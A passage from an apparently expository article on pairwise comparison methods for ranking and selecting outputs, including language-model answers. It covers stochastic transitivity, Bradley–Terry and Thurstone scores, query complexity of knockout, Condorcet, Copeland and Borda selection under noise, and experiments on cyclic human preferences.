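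Thurstone's model is a case of moderate utility if a judge's errors can be correlated. A judge who overrates one bicycle probably overrates the other too, so most of the error cancels when she compares them. The distance d is then the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. Correlated normal errors therefore guarantee moderate transitivity but not strong transitivity.

Random utility models allow any joint distribution of the perceived values, so their choice probabilities can violate even weak transitivity. Picking one of the five raters from the earlier majority-cycle example at random gives such a model. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, found the same pattern in individuals. Of the 26 people whose repeated choices they analysed from two experiments, four violated weak transitivity but still fitted a random utility model.

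Pooled data alone often can't tell us whether a comparison was hard or tastes were mixed. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent. Strong transitivity would require at least 84 percent for the last pair. Perhaps chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But a population with firm tastes gives the same figures:

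| Share of people | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

In this experiment and another on judging images, Si found that differences between people explained the departures from strong transitivity well, so hard comparisons were not needed to explain them.

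Averaging can also hide inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's win probabilities over its twelve sets, four of the five models satisfied weak transitivity and fitted a mixture of rankings. One of the four, Gemini, had not fitted a mixture in any of the twelve sets individually.

### What a score gap measures

Noiseless comparisons reveal only an order. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit her verdicts, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Repeating the comparisons won't narrow down the scores, because she will give the same answers.

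With noisy judgements, we can infer the size of the gap between two outputs from how often judges disagree, but only after assuming a link function. A win probability of 0.9 means a gap of 2.20 in the Bradley–Terry model and 1.28 in Thurstone's. Rescaling can't reconcile the two models, because a win probability of 0.99 implies a gap about 11 times as large as a win probability of 0.6 does under Bradley–Terry, and about 9 times as large under Thurstone.

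If we don't assume a particular link function, we can learn very little about the size of score gaps from three outputs. Suppose P(A ≻ B) is 0.6, P(B ≻ C) is 0.8 and P(A ≻ C) is 0.9. We can set the gap between A and B to 1 and the gap between B and C to anything greater than 1, such as 1.01 or 100, and still draw an increasing curve that gives all three win probabilities. More outputs narrow the possibilities because one curve must fit every pair, but many applications assume the logistic curve instead.

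Even with the right curve, the gap in scores measures how reliably judges prefer one output, which may differ from how much better it is. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, though the typo hardly matters. Si's opposite example is health insurance, where one plan may be much better than another but comparing them is so complicated that people often choose the worse one. A score model fitted to these inconsistent choices would give the plans similar scores despite the large difference in value. When people disagree because their tastes differ, the gap depends on how many people are on each side, not on how much each person cares.

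### Why scores have no zero

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the constant. Analysts set it by convention, usually by making the scores sum to zero or by giving one item a score of zero. Cattelan gives Stockholm a score of zero, using data from 303 Viennese students who compared six universities for a semester abroad. Under Thurstone's model, Paris then scores 0.561 and London 0.982. The difference of 0.421 implies that 66 percent prefer London to Paris, and adding 10 to all six scores wouldn't change that prediction.

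The scores therefore don't show whether any option is good. As Cattelan points out, two people can give identical comparisons even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes all of them. We also can't put scores from two studies on a common scale unless the studies share at least one item.

This affects reward models too. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, we could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the fit to any comparison. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Any link between the two scales comes from how the model generalises across prompts.

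### Near-unanimous pairs

When one output beats another almost every time, we can tell which is judged better but not precisely by how much. Under Bradley–Terry, raising the win probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the difference in scores, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3. Yet 0.99 and 0.999 are hard to tell apart. In 100 comparisons, we would expect one loss at 0.99 and most likely none at 0.999, and 100 straight wins would be unsurprising at either probability. The standard fitting method gives an infinite score to an output that wins every comparison. Cattelan describes corrections that keep the score finite, but its size then depends heavily on the correction used.

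Small errors on lopsided pairs can also greatly change predictions for other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli consider data in which A beats C with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.98. Predicting A against B then means subtracting one large, uncertain score gap from another. They suppose that two models learn the first probability as 0.9801 and 0.9999, errors of about 1 percent in opposite directions. By their formula, the first model gives A a 0.50 chance of beating B and the second gives it 0.995 (the paper prints 0.96).

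### Ranking without scores

Weak stochastic transitivity is enough to guarantee a ranking, with ties allowed, that agrees with the majority on every pair, but this ranking can be hard to find from limited data. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) shows that the usual fitted scores give the right order under strong transitivity but not always under weak transitivity.

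Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, rank outputs without fitting scores to them. The "score" in their maximum score estimator is the number of individual judgements a ranking agrees with minus the number it contradicts, and the estimator is the ranking that maximises this difference. They prove that, with enough judgements spread across the pairs, the share of pairs in the wrong order shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that all raters lean the same way on each pair, however slightly, so raters may differ in reliability but not have opposed tastes.

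The simulations testing the estimator used 500 items and about two comparisons per pair. In one simulation, the better item won about 80 percent of the time when both items came from the same half of the true ranking, and about 70 percent when they came from different halves. These probabilities satisfy weak transitivity but violate strong transitivity. In another simulation, the win probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

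| Simulation | Pairs misordered by Bradley–Terry | By the maximum score estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity fails | 5.39% | 0.32% |
| Bradley–Terry is true | 1.75% | 3.02% |

So ranking doesn't require a score model, though a correct one makes better use of the data. The estimator is also harder to compute, because finding the exact optimum is NP-hard (no known method is fast in all large cases). Zhang and Chen therefore start from an approximate ranking and improve it by reordering three neighbouring items at a time. Their measure of success is also incomplete for choosing a single output, because a ranking can have very few misordered pairs and still put the wrong output first.

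Before relying on weak transitivity, a developer might want evidence that it holds. Most tests assume that it does and look for violations, so a judge can pass because there is too little data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) introduces a test that assumes weak transitivity fails, and rejects that assumption only if the data for every triple are clear enough. Three nearly equal outputs are enough to prevent a positive result, even though choosing any of them might be harmless. Toyoda's simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, which for eight outputs means at least 2,800 judgements. That is feasible for a study of a judge's reliability, but hardly for each prompt a system answers.

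## How many comparisons does each assumption save?

Comparing every pair among 16 outputs takes 120 comparisons, or several times that if the judge is inconsistent and each comparison must be repeated. A system that has to choose an output for every prompt usually makes far fewer comparisons and infers the missing verdicts from an assumption. The arithmetic is simplest when the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair and there are no ties.

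### Counts for a steady judge

If the verdicts are transitive, n − 1 comparisons are enough to find the best of n outputs, or 15 for 16 outputs. We can run a knockout tournament or compare each new output with the winner so far, and either way each comparison eliminates one output. With fewer comparisons, at least two outputs would remain unbeaten, and any of them could be the best.

To find the best output this way, it is enough that one output beats all the others, even if the comparisons aren't fully transitive. With full transitivity, we can also rank all the outputs using few comparisons. We insert them one by one into a sorted list, using binary search to find each one's place. This takes at most 49 comparisons for 16 outputs, and the number grows in proportion to n log n for n outputs.

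A knockout produces a champion even when no output beats all the others. To find out whether the champion is a Condorcet winner, we can compare it with every output it has not yet been compared with. In a 16-output knockout, the champion has already been compared with four outputs, so 11 remain. If the champion beats all 11, it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses to any of them, there is no Condorcet winner, because every other output has already lost a match.

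The total is at most 15 + 11 = 26 comparisons, or 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 for n outputs, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Dey (2016), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, credits Balasubramanian and colleagues with proving in 1997 that no method can guarantee fewer. A running champion would do slightly worse than a knockout. If the final champion took over only in the last comparison, it would still have 14 outputs to meet, for a total of 29 comparisons.

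A Copeland winner, an output with the most wins, always exists, but finding one can take nearly every comparison. Dey's proof uses an odd number of outputs arranged in a circle. With 15 outputs, each beats the next seven, so all of them have seven wins. Suppose we have compared every pair except U and V. If U beats V, as the pattern requires, all 15 outputs tie for first place. If V beats U, V has eight wins and is the only winner. We therefore need the last comparison to know the full set of winners. Naming just one winner takes almost as many comparisons. Hulett (2019), in *Single-Elimination Brackets Fail to Approximate Copeland Winner*, cites a lower bound of n(n − 1)/2 − 2 comparisons for odd n, which is 103 of the 105 in this case.

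Far fewer comparisons are needed when one output is nearly unbeaten. *An Optimal Algorithm for Finding Champions in Tournament Graphs* (Beretta, Nardini and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the Copeland winner loses ℓ matches, the number of comparisons needed is of order ℓn. We need at least ℓ(n − 1), because we have to see every other output lose at least ℓ times and each comparison produces only one loss. An output with fewer known losses could win all its remaining matches and finish with fewer losses than the supposed winner.

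We can reach this order without knowing ℓ by guessing a limit and eliminating outputs once they have lost that many matches:

1. Set the limit at one loss.
2. Play matches among the surviving outputs until all the survivors have met one another. With a limit of α losses, at most 2α − 1 outputs survive.
3. Compare each survivor with every output it has not met.
4. If the best survivor has no more than α losses in total, return it, because every eliminated output has at least α. Otherwise, double the limit and continue from step 2.

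With a limit of one, this is the knockout followed by checks. Higher limits come into play only if the champion fails a check.

| Known in advance | Wanted | Comparisons for 16 outputs | With 11 judge calls for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some output beats all the others | That output | 15 | 165 |
| Nothing | The Condorcet winner, or proof that none exists | Up to 26 | Up to 286 |
| Verdicts are transitive | A full ranking | Up to 49 | Up to 539 |
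| Nothing | The Copeland winner | Up to 120 | Up to 1,320 |

The last column uses the eleven calls per pair that Yagubyan's judges needed, on average, for a reliable majority.

The methods also differ in how many rounds they take, and each round has to wait for the one before. A knockout of 16 takes four rounds, and the checks add a fifth round. A running champion takes 15. If the judge is an AI model that can handle many calls at once, all 120 comparisons can run in a single round, so the method that uses the most comparisons may also be the fastest. Beretta and colleagues give a version of their method for such batches, with almost no increase in the total number of comparisons.

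### Acyclicity alone saves little

With ties, quasi-transitive verdicts still require only n − 1 comparisons, provided the running champion keeps its place whenever it ties. Verdicts that are merely acyclic can require far more.

Suppose 16 outputs form a hidden chain in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on, while every other pair ties. There is no cycle, and only the first output is undominated. To rule out any other output, we have to find the one output that beats it. Only 15 of the 120 pairs have a winner, so a comparison chosen at random has a one-in-eight chance of ruling out an output.

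With n outputs the chance is 2/n, and ruling out half of them takes roughly n²/4 comparisons. We could instead pick a candidate and compare it with every other output, but that takes up to n − 1 comparisons per candidate, and we can't tell which candidate to try. The number of comparisons needed to find the undominated output therefore still grows with the square of n.

### How badly a knockout can choose

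A knockout makes the same 15 comparisons whether or not one output beats all the others. For the case where none does, Hulett measured the champion's quality as its Copeland score divided by the highest in the field. With n outputs, the worst-case ratio is exactly (log₂ n)/(n − 2).

In the worst case for 16 outputs, output A beats 14 of the others, while output Z beats only the four it meets in the knockout, including A. Z becomes champion with 4 wins to A's 14, a ratio of 0.29. With 1,024 outputs, the champion could have 10 wins when another output has 1,022. Picking an output at random takes no comparisons and gives an expected score of at least half the highest, because the average output wins half its matches.

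Drawing the matches at random protects against this example. A loses only if it meets Z before anything else has knocked Z out. By my calculation, which adds up the chances of that meeting in each round, A wins at least 87 percent of the time. But Hulett proves that even a random draw does badly in some other fields. For these, the expected fraction shrinks like 2 to the power of minus a multiple of √log n, which eventually falls below any fixed level, including the one-half that a random pick guarantees.

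The proof divides the outputs into weak, mediocre and strong. A weak output can win if strong outputs beat mediocre ones, mediocre outputs beat weak ones, and weak outputs beat strong ones. When nearly all the outputs are mediocre, the strong ones beat the most other outputs and the weak ones beat the fewest. In the early rounds the strong outputs advance by beating mediocre ones, and their share of the field roughly doubles each round. Once they make up most of the field, the few surviving weak outputs start to beat them. This needs a large field, so the theorem gives little reason to worry about a weak winner among 8 or 16 outputs with a random draw.

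Extra comparisons can raise the guaranteed number of wins. With 16 outputs, we can run one knockout round, compare all pairs of the eight survivors, and return the survivor with the most wins, using 8 + 28 = 36 comparisons. At least one survivor must win four or more of its seven matches against the others, so the returned output has at least five wins in total, compared with four for a pure knockout. Like the knockout, this hybrid always returns a Condorcet winner if there is one. Hulett shows that among methods with this property, a pure knockout gives the best possible guarantee for n − 1 comparisons, and hybrids of this kind give close to the best guarantee when more comparisons are allowed.

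### What noise adds

When a judge can give different answers on the same pair, the number of judgements needed depends on the margin Δ, which is the better output's win probability minus one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of m independent judgements is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mΔ²). To keep this risk below 5 percent, 10 judgements are enough at a win probability of 0.9, 150 at 0.6, and about 15,000 at 0.51. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed.

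Errors also accumulate over a series of matches. If the better output wins each match with 95 percent probability, the best of 16 outputs wins all four of its matches in a knockout 81 percent of the time. If it instead starts as the running champion, it has to win 15 matches, which happens 46 percent of the time.

Computer scientists call this the dueling bandits problem when the method can choose each pair based on earlier verdicts. Busa-Fekete and colleagues distinguish two goals. One is to identify a good output with as few comparisons as possible. The other is to keep total regret low, where a comparison adds more regret the worse its outputs are than the best one. Regret matters when users see the outputs during the search. If they see only the final choice, the number of comparisons is the natural measure.

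No fixed number of comparisons can reliably separate two outputs that are almost equally good. In *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues (2017) therefore accept an approximately best output, one that no other output beats with probability greater than 1/2 + ε, and allow the method to fail with probability at most δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, at least 95 percent of runs must return an output that no other beats more than 60 percent of the time. The bounds below describe how the number of comparisons grows with the number of outputs, n, when ε and δ stay fixed.

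### Why weak transitivity doesn't make the search cheap

Weak stochastic transitivity guarantees a majority ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that a knockout with few comparisons will find an approximately best output. *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding one under this assumption can still take a number of comparisons proportional to n².

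The hidden chain shows why, once tiny margins replace its ties. Rank 16 outputs from first to last. Each output beats the next one down with probability 0.9. In every other pair, the higher-ranked output wins with probability 0.500001. Then the argument runs as follows:

1. The higher-ranked output always has a win probability above one half, so weak transitivity holds.
2. Every output except the first loses to the one just above it with probability 0.9. With ε = 0.1, only the first output is approximately best.
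3. Comparing two outputs that aren't neighbours is practically a coin toss. With any reasonable number of comparisons, it reveals nothing about which of them ranks higher.
4. Only 15 of the 120 pairs are informative, and each of them rules out only one output. The search is the same as for the chain with ties, except that each comparison also needs a few repetitions.

The ranking exists, but most of it can't be observed. Assuming the stochastic triangle inequality, which limits how large the margin between two outputs can be, doesn't help either, because the example already satisfies it.

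Moderate transitivity rules out the example, because the first output would have to beat the third at least nine times in ten. A clear win then shows up in many pairs instead of one. Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues give a method that needs only a number of comparisons proportional to n under this condition. Moderate transitivity is much more believable than assuming a single score for each output, because it still allows some comparisons to be harder than others, as with the bicycles and the pony.

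A 2026 paper on the same problem credits this group with a linear bound under weak transitivity. That bound can't hold for approximately best outputs as defined above, because the chain is a counterexample.

### Strong transitivity finds the top but not the order

Under strong transitivity, we can find an approximately best output by keeping one current champion and comparing each new challenger with it. In the version that Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues analyse, a challenger takes over only if it appears to beat the champion by more than about ε/2. If the best output fails to replace the champion, then, barring an error, its margin over the champion is less than ε. Strong transitivity implies that no other output can beat the champion by more than the best one does, so the champion is already approximately best, and any later champion can only be better.

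The method makes (2/ε²) log(2n/δ) judgements for each challenger, where log is the natural logarithm. For 16 outputs with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,300 judgements per challenger and 19,400 in all. These numbers are for a worst-case guarantee, and *Escaping the Verifier* uses only four judgements per match. A linear bound means that doubling the number of outputs roughly doubles the number of judgements, but the total for a particular prompt can still be large.

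The total grows slightly faster than n because each comparison must be more reliable as the number of comparisons rises. Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues remove this extra factor. They first find a fairly good output in a random sample, then discard every output that isn't clearly better than it, and run the more careful procedure on the short list that remains.

Ranking all the outputs is harder than finding an approximately best one. Suppose the first of 16 outputs always beats the last, and every other pair is practically a coin toss, with the higher-ranked output very slightly favoured. This example satisfies strong transitivity. Almost any order that puts the first output above the last is an acceptable approximate ranking, but only one of the 120 pairs reveals which two outputs these are. For n outputs, a method that makes n²/20 comparisons will probably never try that pair, so it can't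 rank reliably. Finding an approximately best output is easy here, because every output except the last is good enough.

The triangle inequality excludes this case, because two negligible margins can't add up to a decisive win. With strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues find an approximate ranking with on the order of n log n comparisons, the same growth as for sorting with a steady judge. But *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) notes that the triangle inequality fails in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from a central ranking.

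| Assumption about win probabilities | Approximately best output | Approximate ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | n² | n², up to a logarithmic factor |
| Moderate transitivity | n | n², up to a logarithmic factor |
| Strong transitivity | n | n², up to a logarithmic factor |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | n | n log n |
| None, with Borda score as the goal | n | n log n |

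### The Borda winner needs no assumption

The last row of the table shows that finding the Borda winner takes few comparisons even when the verdicts are full of cycles. This is because an output's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Each comparison with a random opponent therefore measures the score directly, and we never need to know how the output fares against any particular rival. Finding the highest score becomes an ordinary bandit problem, like finding the slot machine that pays out most often.

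Part of the saving comes from a looser meaning of "approximately best". In the noisy chain of 16 outputs, the first has a Borda score of about 0.527, the last about 0.473, and all the others almost exactly 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, all 16 count as approximately Borda-best, including outputs that lose to a neighbour nine times in ten. Separating the first output from the rest by Borda score would require a tolerance of roughly 1/n. Measuring one score that precisely takes on the order of n² comparisons, so measuring all n scores takes on the order of n³, while searching for the informative pairs takes only on the order of n².

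### Assuming Bradley–Terry scores saves almost nothing more

The Bradley–Terry model assumes much more than strong transitivity but usually doesn't save more comparisons. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) proves this using a method that assumes nothing about the win probabilities. The method repeatedly compares each undecided output with a random opponent, keeps a range of plausible Borda scores for each, and settles an output's place once its range no longer overlaps the relevant others.

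The method needs a number of comparisons close to the sum of 1/gap² over the outputs to find the top one, where an output's gap is the difference between its Borda score and that of the best output (or, for the best output itself, that of the runner-up). Heckel and colleagues show that even when the Bradley–Terry model is true and a method relies on it, the method still needs a number of comparisons proportional to the same sum. Assuming the model can therefore save at most a logarithmic factor, apart from constants. The result also holds for Thurstone's model.

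This result holds only if the goal is to rank by Borda score, which gives the same order as the model's own scores whenever the model is true, and if win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. If all win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, the guaranteed minimum is 0.164 · log(1/2δ) times the sum. If they range from 1/4 to 3/4, the constant falls to 0.07, and it keeps falling as they become more extreme.

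The model can save many comparisons when the judge gives nearly the same verdict every time. If the better output always wins, the top two outputs have the same results except in their match against each other, so their Borda scores differ by only 1/(n − 1). Finding the top output then takes order n² log n comparisons by measuring scores against random opponents, but order n log n with a method based on sorting. This exception could matter for AI judges whose verdicts rarely change.

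In simulations with ten outputs, Heckel and colleagues' assumption-free method needed fewer comparisons than two methods specialised for the Bradley–Terry model, unless the largest win probability was very close to 1. They then replaced some of the Bradley–Terry probabilities with random numbers. The specialised methods began to fail even when the probabilities departed only slightly from the model, and they failed very often when the departures were larger. The assumption-free method kept working. Neither specialised method was designed for such data, but a developer rarely knows how closely real judgements follow the model.

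Accepting a few mistakes can save more comparisons than assuming a model. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) considers picking the top tenth of a large set of n items when neighbouring Borda scores differ by about 1/n. An exact answer takes order n² comparisons if the method can adapt as it goes, and order n³ if it must fix all the pairs in advance. If a tenth of the chosen items are allowed to be wrong, an adaptive method needs only order 100n. For 1,000 outputs, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 comparisons instead of a million. This saving is more relevant to making a shortlist, such as a set of training examples, than to choosing one answer.

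### Finding a Condorcet winner from noisy duels

*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) assumes only that some output beats all the others. The obvious way to identify that output is to show that it beats each opponent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons this takes is the sum of 1/Δ² over its opponents, which is very large if even one match is close.

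Their method can also work by elimination. An output that loses to any other can't be the Condorcet winner, so finding one clear defeat for every output but the winner is enough. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.51, while seven of the other 14 outputs beat B with probability 0.8. Confirming A's win directly takes about 1/0.01², or 10,000 in these units. Finding one of B's seven clear defeats takes about 16/(7 × 0.3²), or 25, and confirming it takes another 11.

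Strong transitivity would rule this example out, because A would have to beat B at least as often as the seven do. The best output would then always be the one that beats each other output most clearly, so going through other outputs saves no comparisons. The new method therefore helps most when the judgements violate strong transitivity.

Elimination relies on the premise that some output is unbeaten. If every output loses to another, elimination can find a defeat for all but one and return the last without making a comparison that it loses. If an output wins direct comparisons with all the others, we know it is unbeaten without relying on that premise.

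Saad and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, even if the judgements also satisfy weak transitivity. So if we already know that some output beats all the others, also knowing that a complete majority ranking exists saves essentially no comparisons. In their simulations with 64 outputs and an allowed error of 10 percent, the method needed fewer comparisons than MidSearch (2024) in every setting they tried. Explore–Verify (2016) was sometimes competitive at that size, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster as they increased the number of outputs from 100 to 900.

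Strong transitivity also helps when the goal is low regret. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, want two runs of a method to be likely to compare the same pairs, even when the judges' answers differ. This matters when collecting preference data for language models, for example, because the pairs chosen determine the reward model's training data. In their example, which violates strong transitivity, A beats B with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.80, while B beats C with probability 0.95. A is the Condorcet winner, but its average probability of winning, or Borda score, is 0.675 and B's is 0.70. A method that drops every output whose Borda score is clearly below the highest could discard A.

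To avoid removing the best output, the general method removes only the output with the lowest average, then measures the averages again. Under strong transitivity, the best output has the highest average in every set that contains it, so a second method can remove several outputs at once. Its bound on regret grows as n² instead of n⁴, apart from a factor common to both. Both methods also assume a form of the triangle inequality.

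### Choosing among sampled answers

Beretta and colleagues tested their method on question answering, where a system has to pick one answer from a pool of candidates. The usual approach used a trained model to compare every pair and returned the answer with the most wins. Their method also found an answer with the most wins, but up to 13 times faster. They had expected a large saving because the best answer should lose few comparisons when the model is accurate, which keeps ℓ small. The same reasoning applies to answers sampled from a language model, provided that one is clearly better than the rest. If several are about equally good, even the leading answer may lose many comparisons, and the number of comparisons needed rises towards that of comparing every pair.

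For small samples, the counts for a steady judge are a useful guide. Guan and Du's knockout of eight answers takes seven matches, or 35 judge calls if five AI judges vote on each. Checking the champion against the four answers it didn't meet would add 20 calls, for a total of 55, while comparing all pairs would take 140. If the champion loses one of these checks, then no answer beats all the others, which we couldn't have learned from the knockout alone.

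## How consistent are human raters?

A cycle can leave a set of outputs with no best member, so it matters whether human raters produce cycles. Psychologists have studied whether one person can have cyclic preferences since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to compare gambles or imaginary people rather than texts. Cyclic preferences in groups are a separate problem, because a group can have them even when every member is consistent.

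### Cycles in one person's choices

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), May had people choose between two prospective partners at a time. Each candidate lacked one of three qualities: intelligence, looks or wealth. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), a significant share of the participants had the same cycle in their preferences. May argued that in many economic situations no utility scale, even one that only ranks options, comes close to describing people's preferences.

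Each participant compared each pair only once, though, so some of the cycles may have been slips. Slips can also produce cycles that share a direction. If most people rank the candidates A, B, C, a single slip between A and C gives the cycle A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, while the opposite cycle would take two slips. But people should rarely confuse A and C, because they rank them first and last.

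In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed the options to produce cycles and repeated each comparison many times. He started from a rule that looks sensible. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so when two applicants' scores differ by three points or less, she picks the more experienced one. Suppose applicants A, B and C score 120, 123 and 126, and have six, four and two years of experience. A beats B and B beats C on experience, but C beats A because C scores six points more, so the preferences form a cycle.

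Tversky turned this into five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, and between a and e by the chance of winning.

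He tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices fitted the pattern. They then compared every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. One of them chose the larger prize in 75 to 85 percent of comparisons between neighbours, but chose a over e only 15 percent of the time. Afterwards the students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

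In a second experiment, Tversky described fictional college applicants by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He selected 15 of 36 students in a similar way. In their choices, 31 percent of triples were cyclic, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected from noisy choices that satisfied weak transitivity.

We can't tell from these experiments how common cycles are, and Tversky said he was only asking whether reliable cycles were possible. When he gave the five gambles to 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern that produces a cycle, but only six did when the gaps between the chances of winning were larger.

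### Telling a cycle from a change of mind

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that one person's repeated choices can form a majority cycle without her preferences being cyclic. Their example is a professor who lets a student choose two possible meeting places and then picks the nearer one. She teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building on each of those days. On any given day, she ranks all three possible places by distance, but the ranking changes with the building. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two-thirds of the time.

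A better test allows for such changes. Suppose a person always answers from some ranking, but the ranking can vary. Then for any three options, her win probabilities satisfy P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2, the same limit that applies to a group of people with firm rankings. The professor's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she passes. With up to five options and no ties, these limits are the only ones that varying rankings impose.

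Observed proportions can exceed the limit by chance, so the test has several steps:

1. Check the limit for every three options, in both directions. If the proportions satisfy all of them, varying rankings fit the data perfectly.
2. Otherwise, find the win probabilities within the limits that make the data most likely.
3. Compare that likelihood with the likelihood under the observed proportions. A large drop is evidence of a real cycle.
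4. Judge the size of the drop against a weighted mixture of chi-squared distributions, known as chi-bar-squared. The ordinary chi-squared distribution doesn't apply because the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of the permitted region.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six exceeded the limits somewhere, but only one did so significantly. That student chose gamble d over e all 20 times and e over a 15 times. Someone who always ranks d above e must also rank d above a whenever she ranks e above a, so we would expect about 15 or more choices of d over a, but the student made only eight. The student with the neat pattern of 75 to 85 percent passed the test because none of the relevant sums was higher than 2.15, an excess that could easily be due to chance with 20 comparisons per pair.

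The same researchers reanalysed 107 data sets, including May's, that pooled many people's choices. Only four violated the limits significantly, about as many as chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the limits significantly, both from the same student. In simulations with the same number of comparisons, the test detected about 77 percent of randomly chosen departures from the limits.

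A person can pass the test and still have a cycle. Someone with a fixed cycle who follows each preference only two-thirds of the time gives a sum of exactly 2, which passes. Pooled data are even weaker evidence, because a few people with cycles can go unnoticed among the rest. Still, the results show that changing rankings can explain most of the choices that earlier researchers counted as intransitive.

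Counting cycles would be a poor substitute for the test. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this by ranking the numbers from 0 to 101 and reversing one pair. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one cyclic triple, while reversing 0 and 101 creates 100. In their own experiment, the student with significant violations had 29 cyclic triples in one set of gambles and 46 in another, but twelve data sets that passed the test had more than 29.

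Later experiments disagree about how often real cycles occur. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of rules like the employer's and found that few people's choices fitted any of them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a different rule, which is to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to pay more. Three dice show how this rule can cycle:

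- A has the faces 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9.
- B has the faces 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8.
- C has the faces 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7.

Three dice, A, B and C, can all average 5 and still form a cycle in which A rolls higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, each with probability 5/9. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference among the lotteries they tested, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choices. People's choices from larger sets were also inconsistent with their choices from smaller ones.

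So some people do seem to have real cycles, especially when an experimenter designs options to bring them out. Similar trade-offs could arise by accident among a language model's outputs. For example, each of several drafts might be a little friendlier and a little less accurate than the one before, and a rater might overlook each small loss of accuracy.

### Is a cycle a mistake?

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She owns A and pays a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. She now has A again but is three cents poorer, and she is willing to repeat the same trades.

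She could notice what is happening and refuse a trade. Tversky gives another argument that applies more directly to choosing an output. If preferences are cyclic, the winner depends on the order of the comparisons. When three outputs form a cycle and we compare each new one with the current winner, the last one always wins, regardless of its quality.

This can happen without anyone noticing. Tversky describes a car buyer who plans to spend $2,089 on a basic model. He adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs little compared with the car. He ends up with a $2,593 car but would rather have the basic one. A procedure that compares each draft only with the one before could likewise end with a draft that raters like less than the first. The same could happen with Luce's cups of coffee.

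Most of Tversky's participants agreed that people's preferences should be transitive, and one student who saw his own cycle said he must have made a mistake. But when Tversky explained the rule behind the cycle, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose. Tversky doubted that such choices were necessarily irrational, because a shortcut may usually give nearly the right answer with less work than weighing every attribute of a complicated option. His gambles exploited one shortcut more systematically than everyday choices usually do.

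Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, defends cycles more directly. He argues that a person with a cycle can still choose among the three options, which critics deny because she prefers another option to each one. Pairwise preferences determine only choices from pairs, he says, and choosing from three options needs a further rule. His rule is to average how strongly the person prefers each option to the others in the set, much as the Borda score averages win probabilities. If all three averages are equal, she can pick any option, as she would in a tie. As with Borda scores, adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two.

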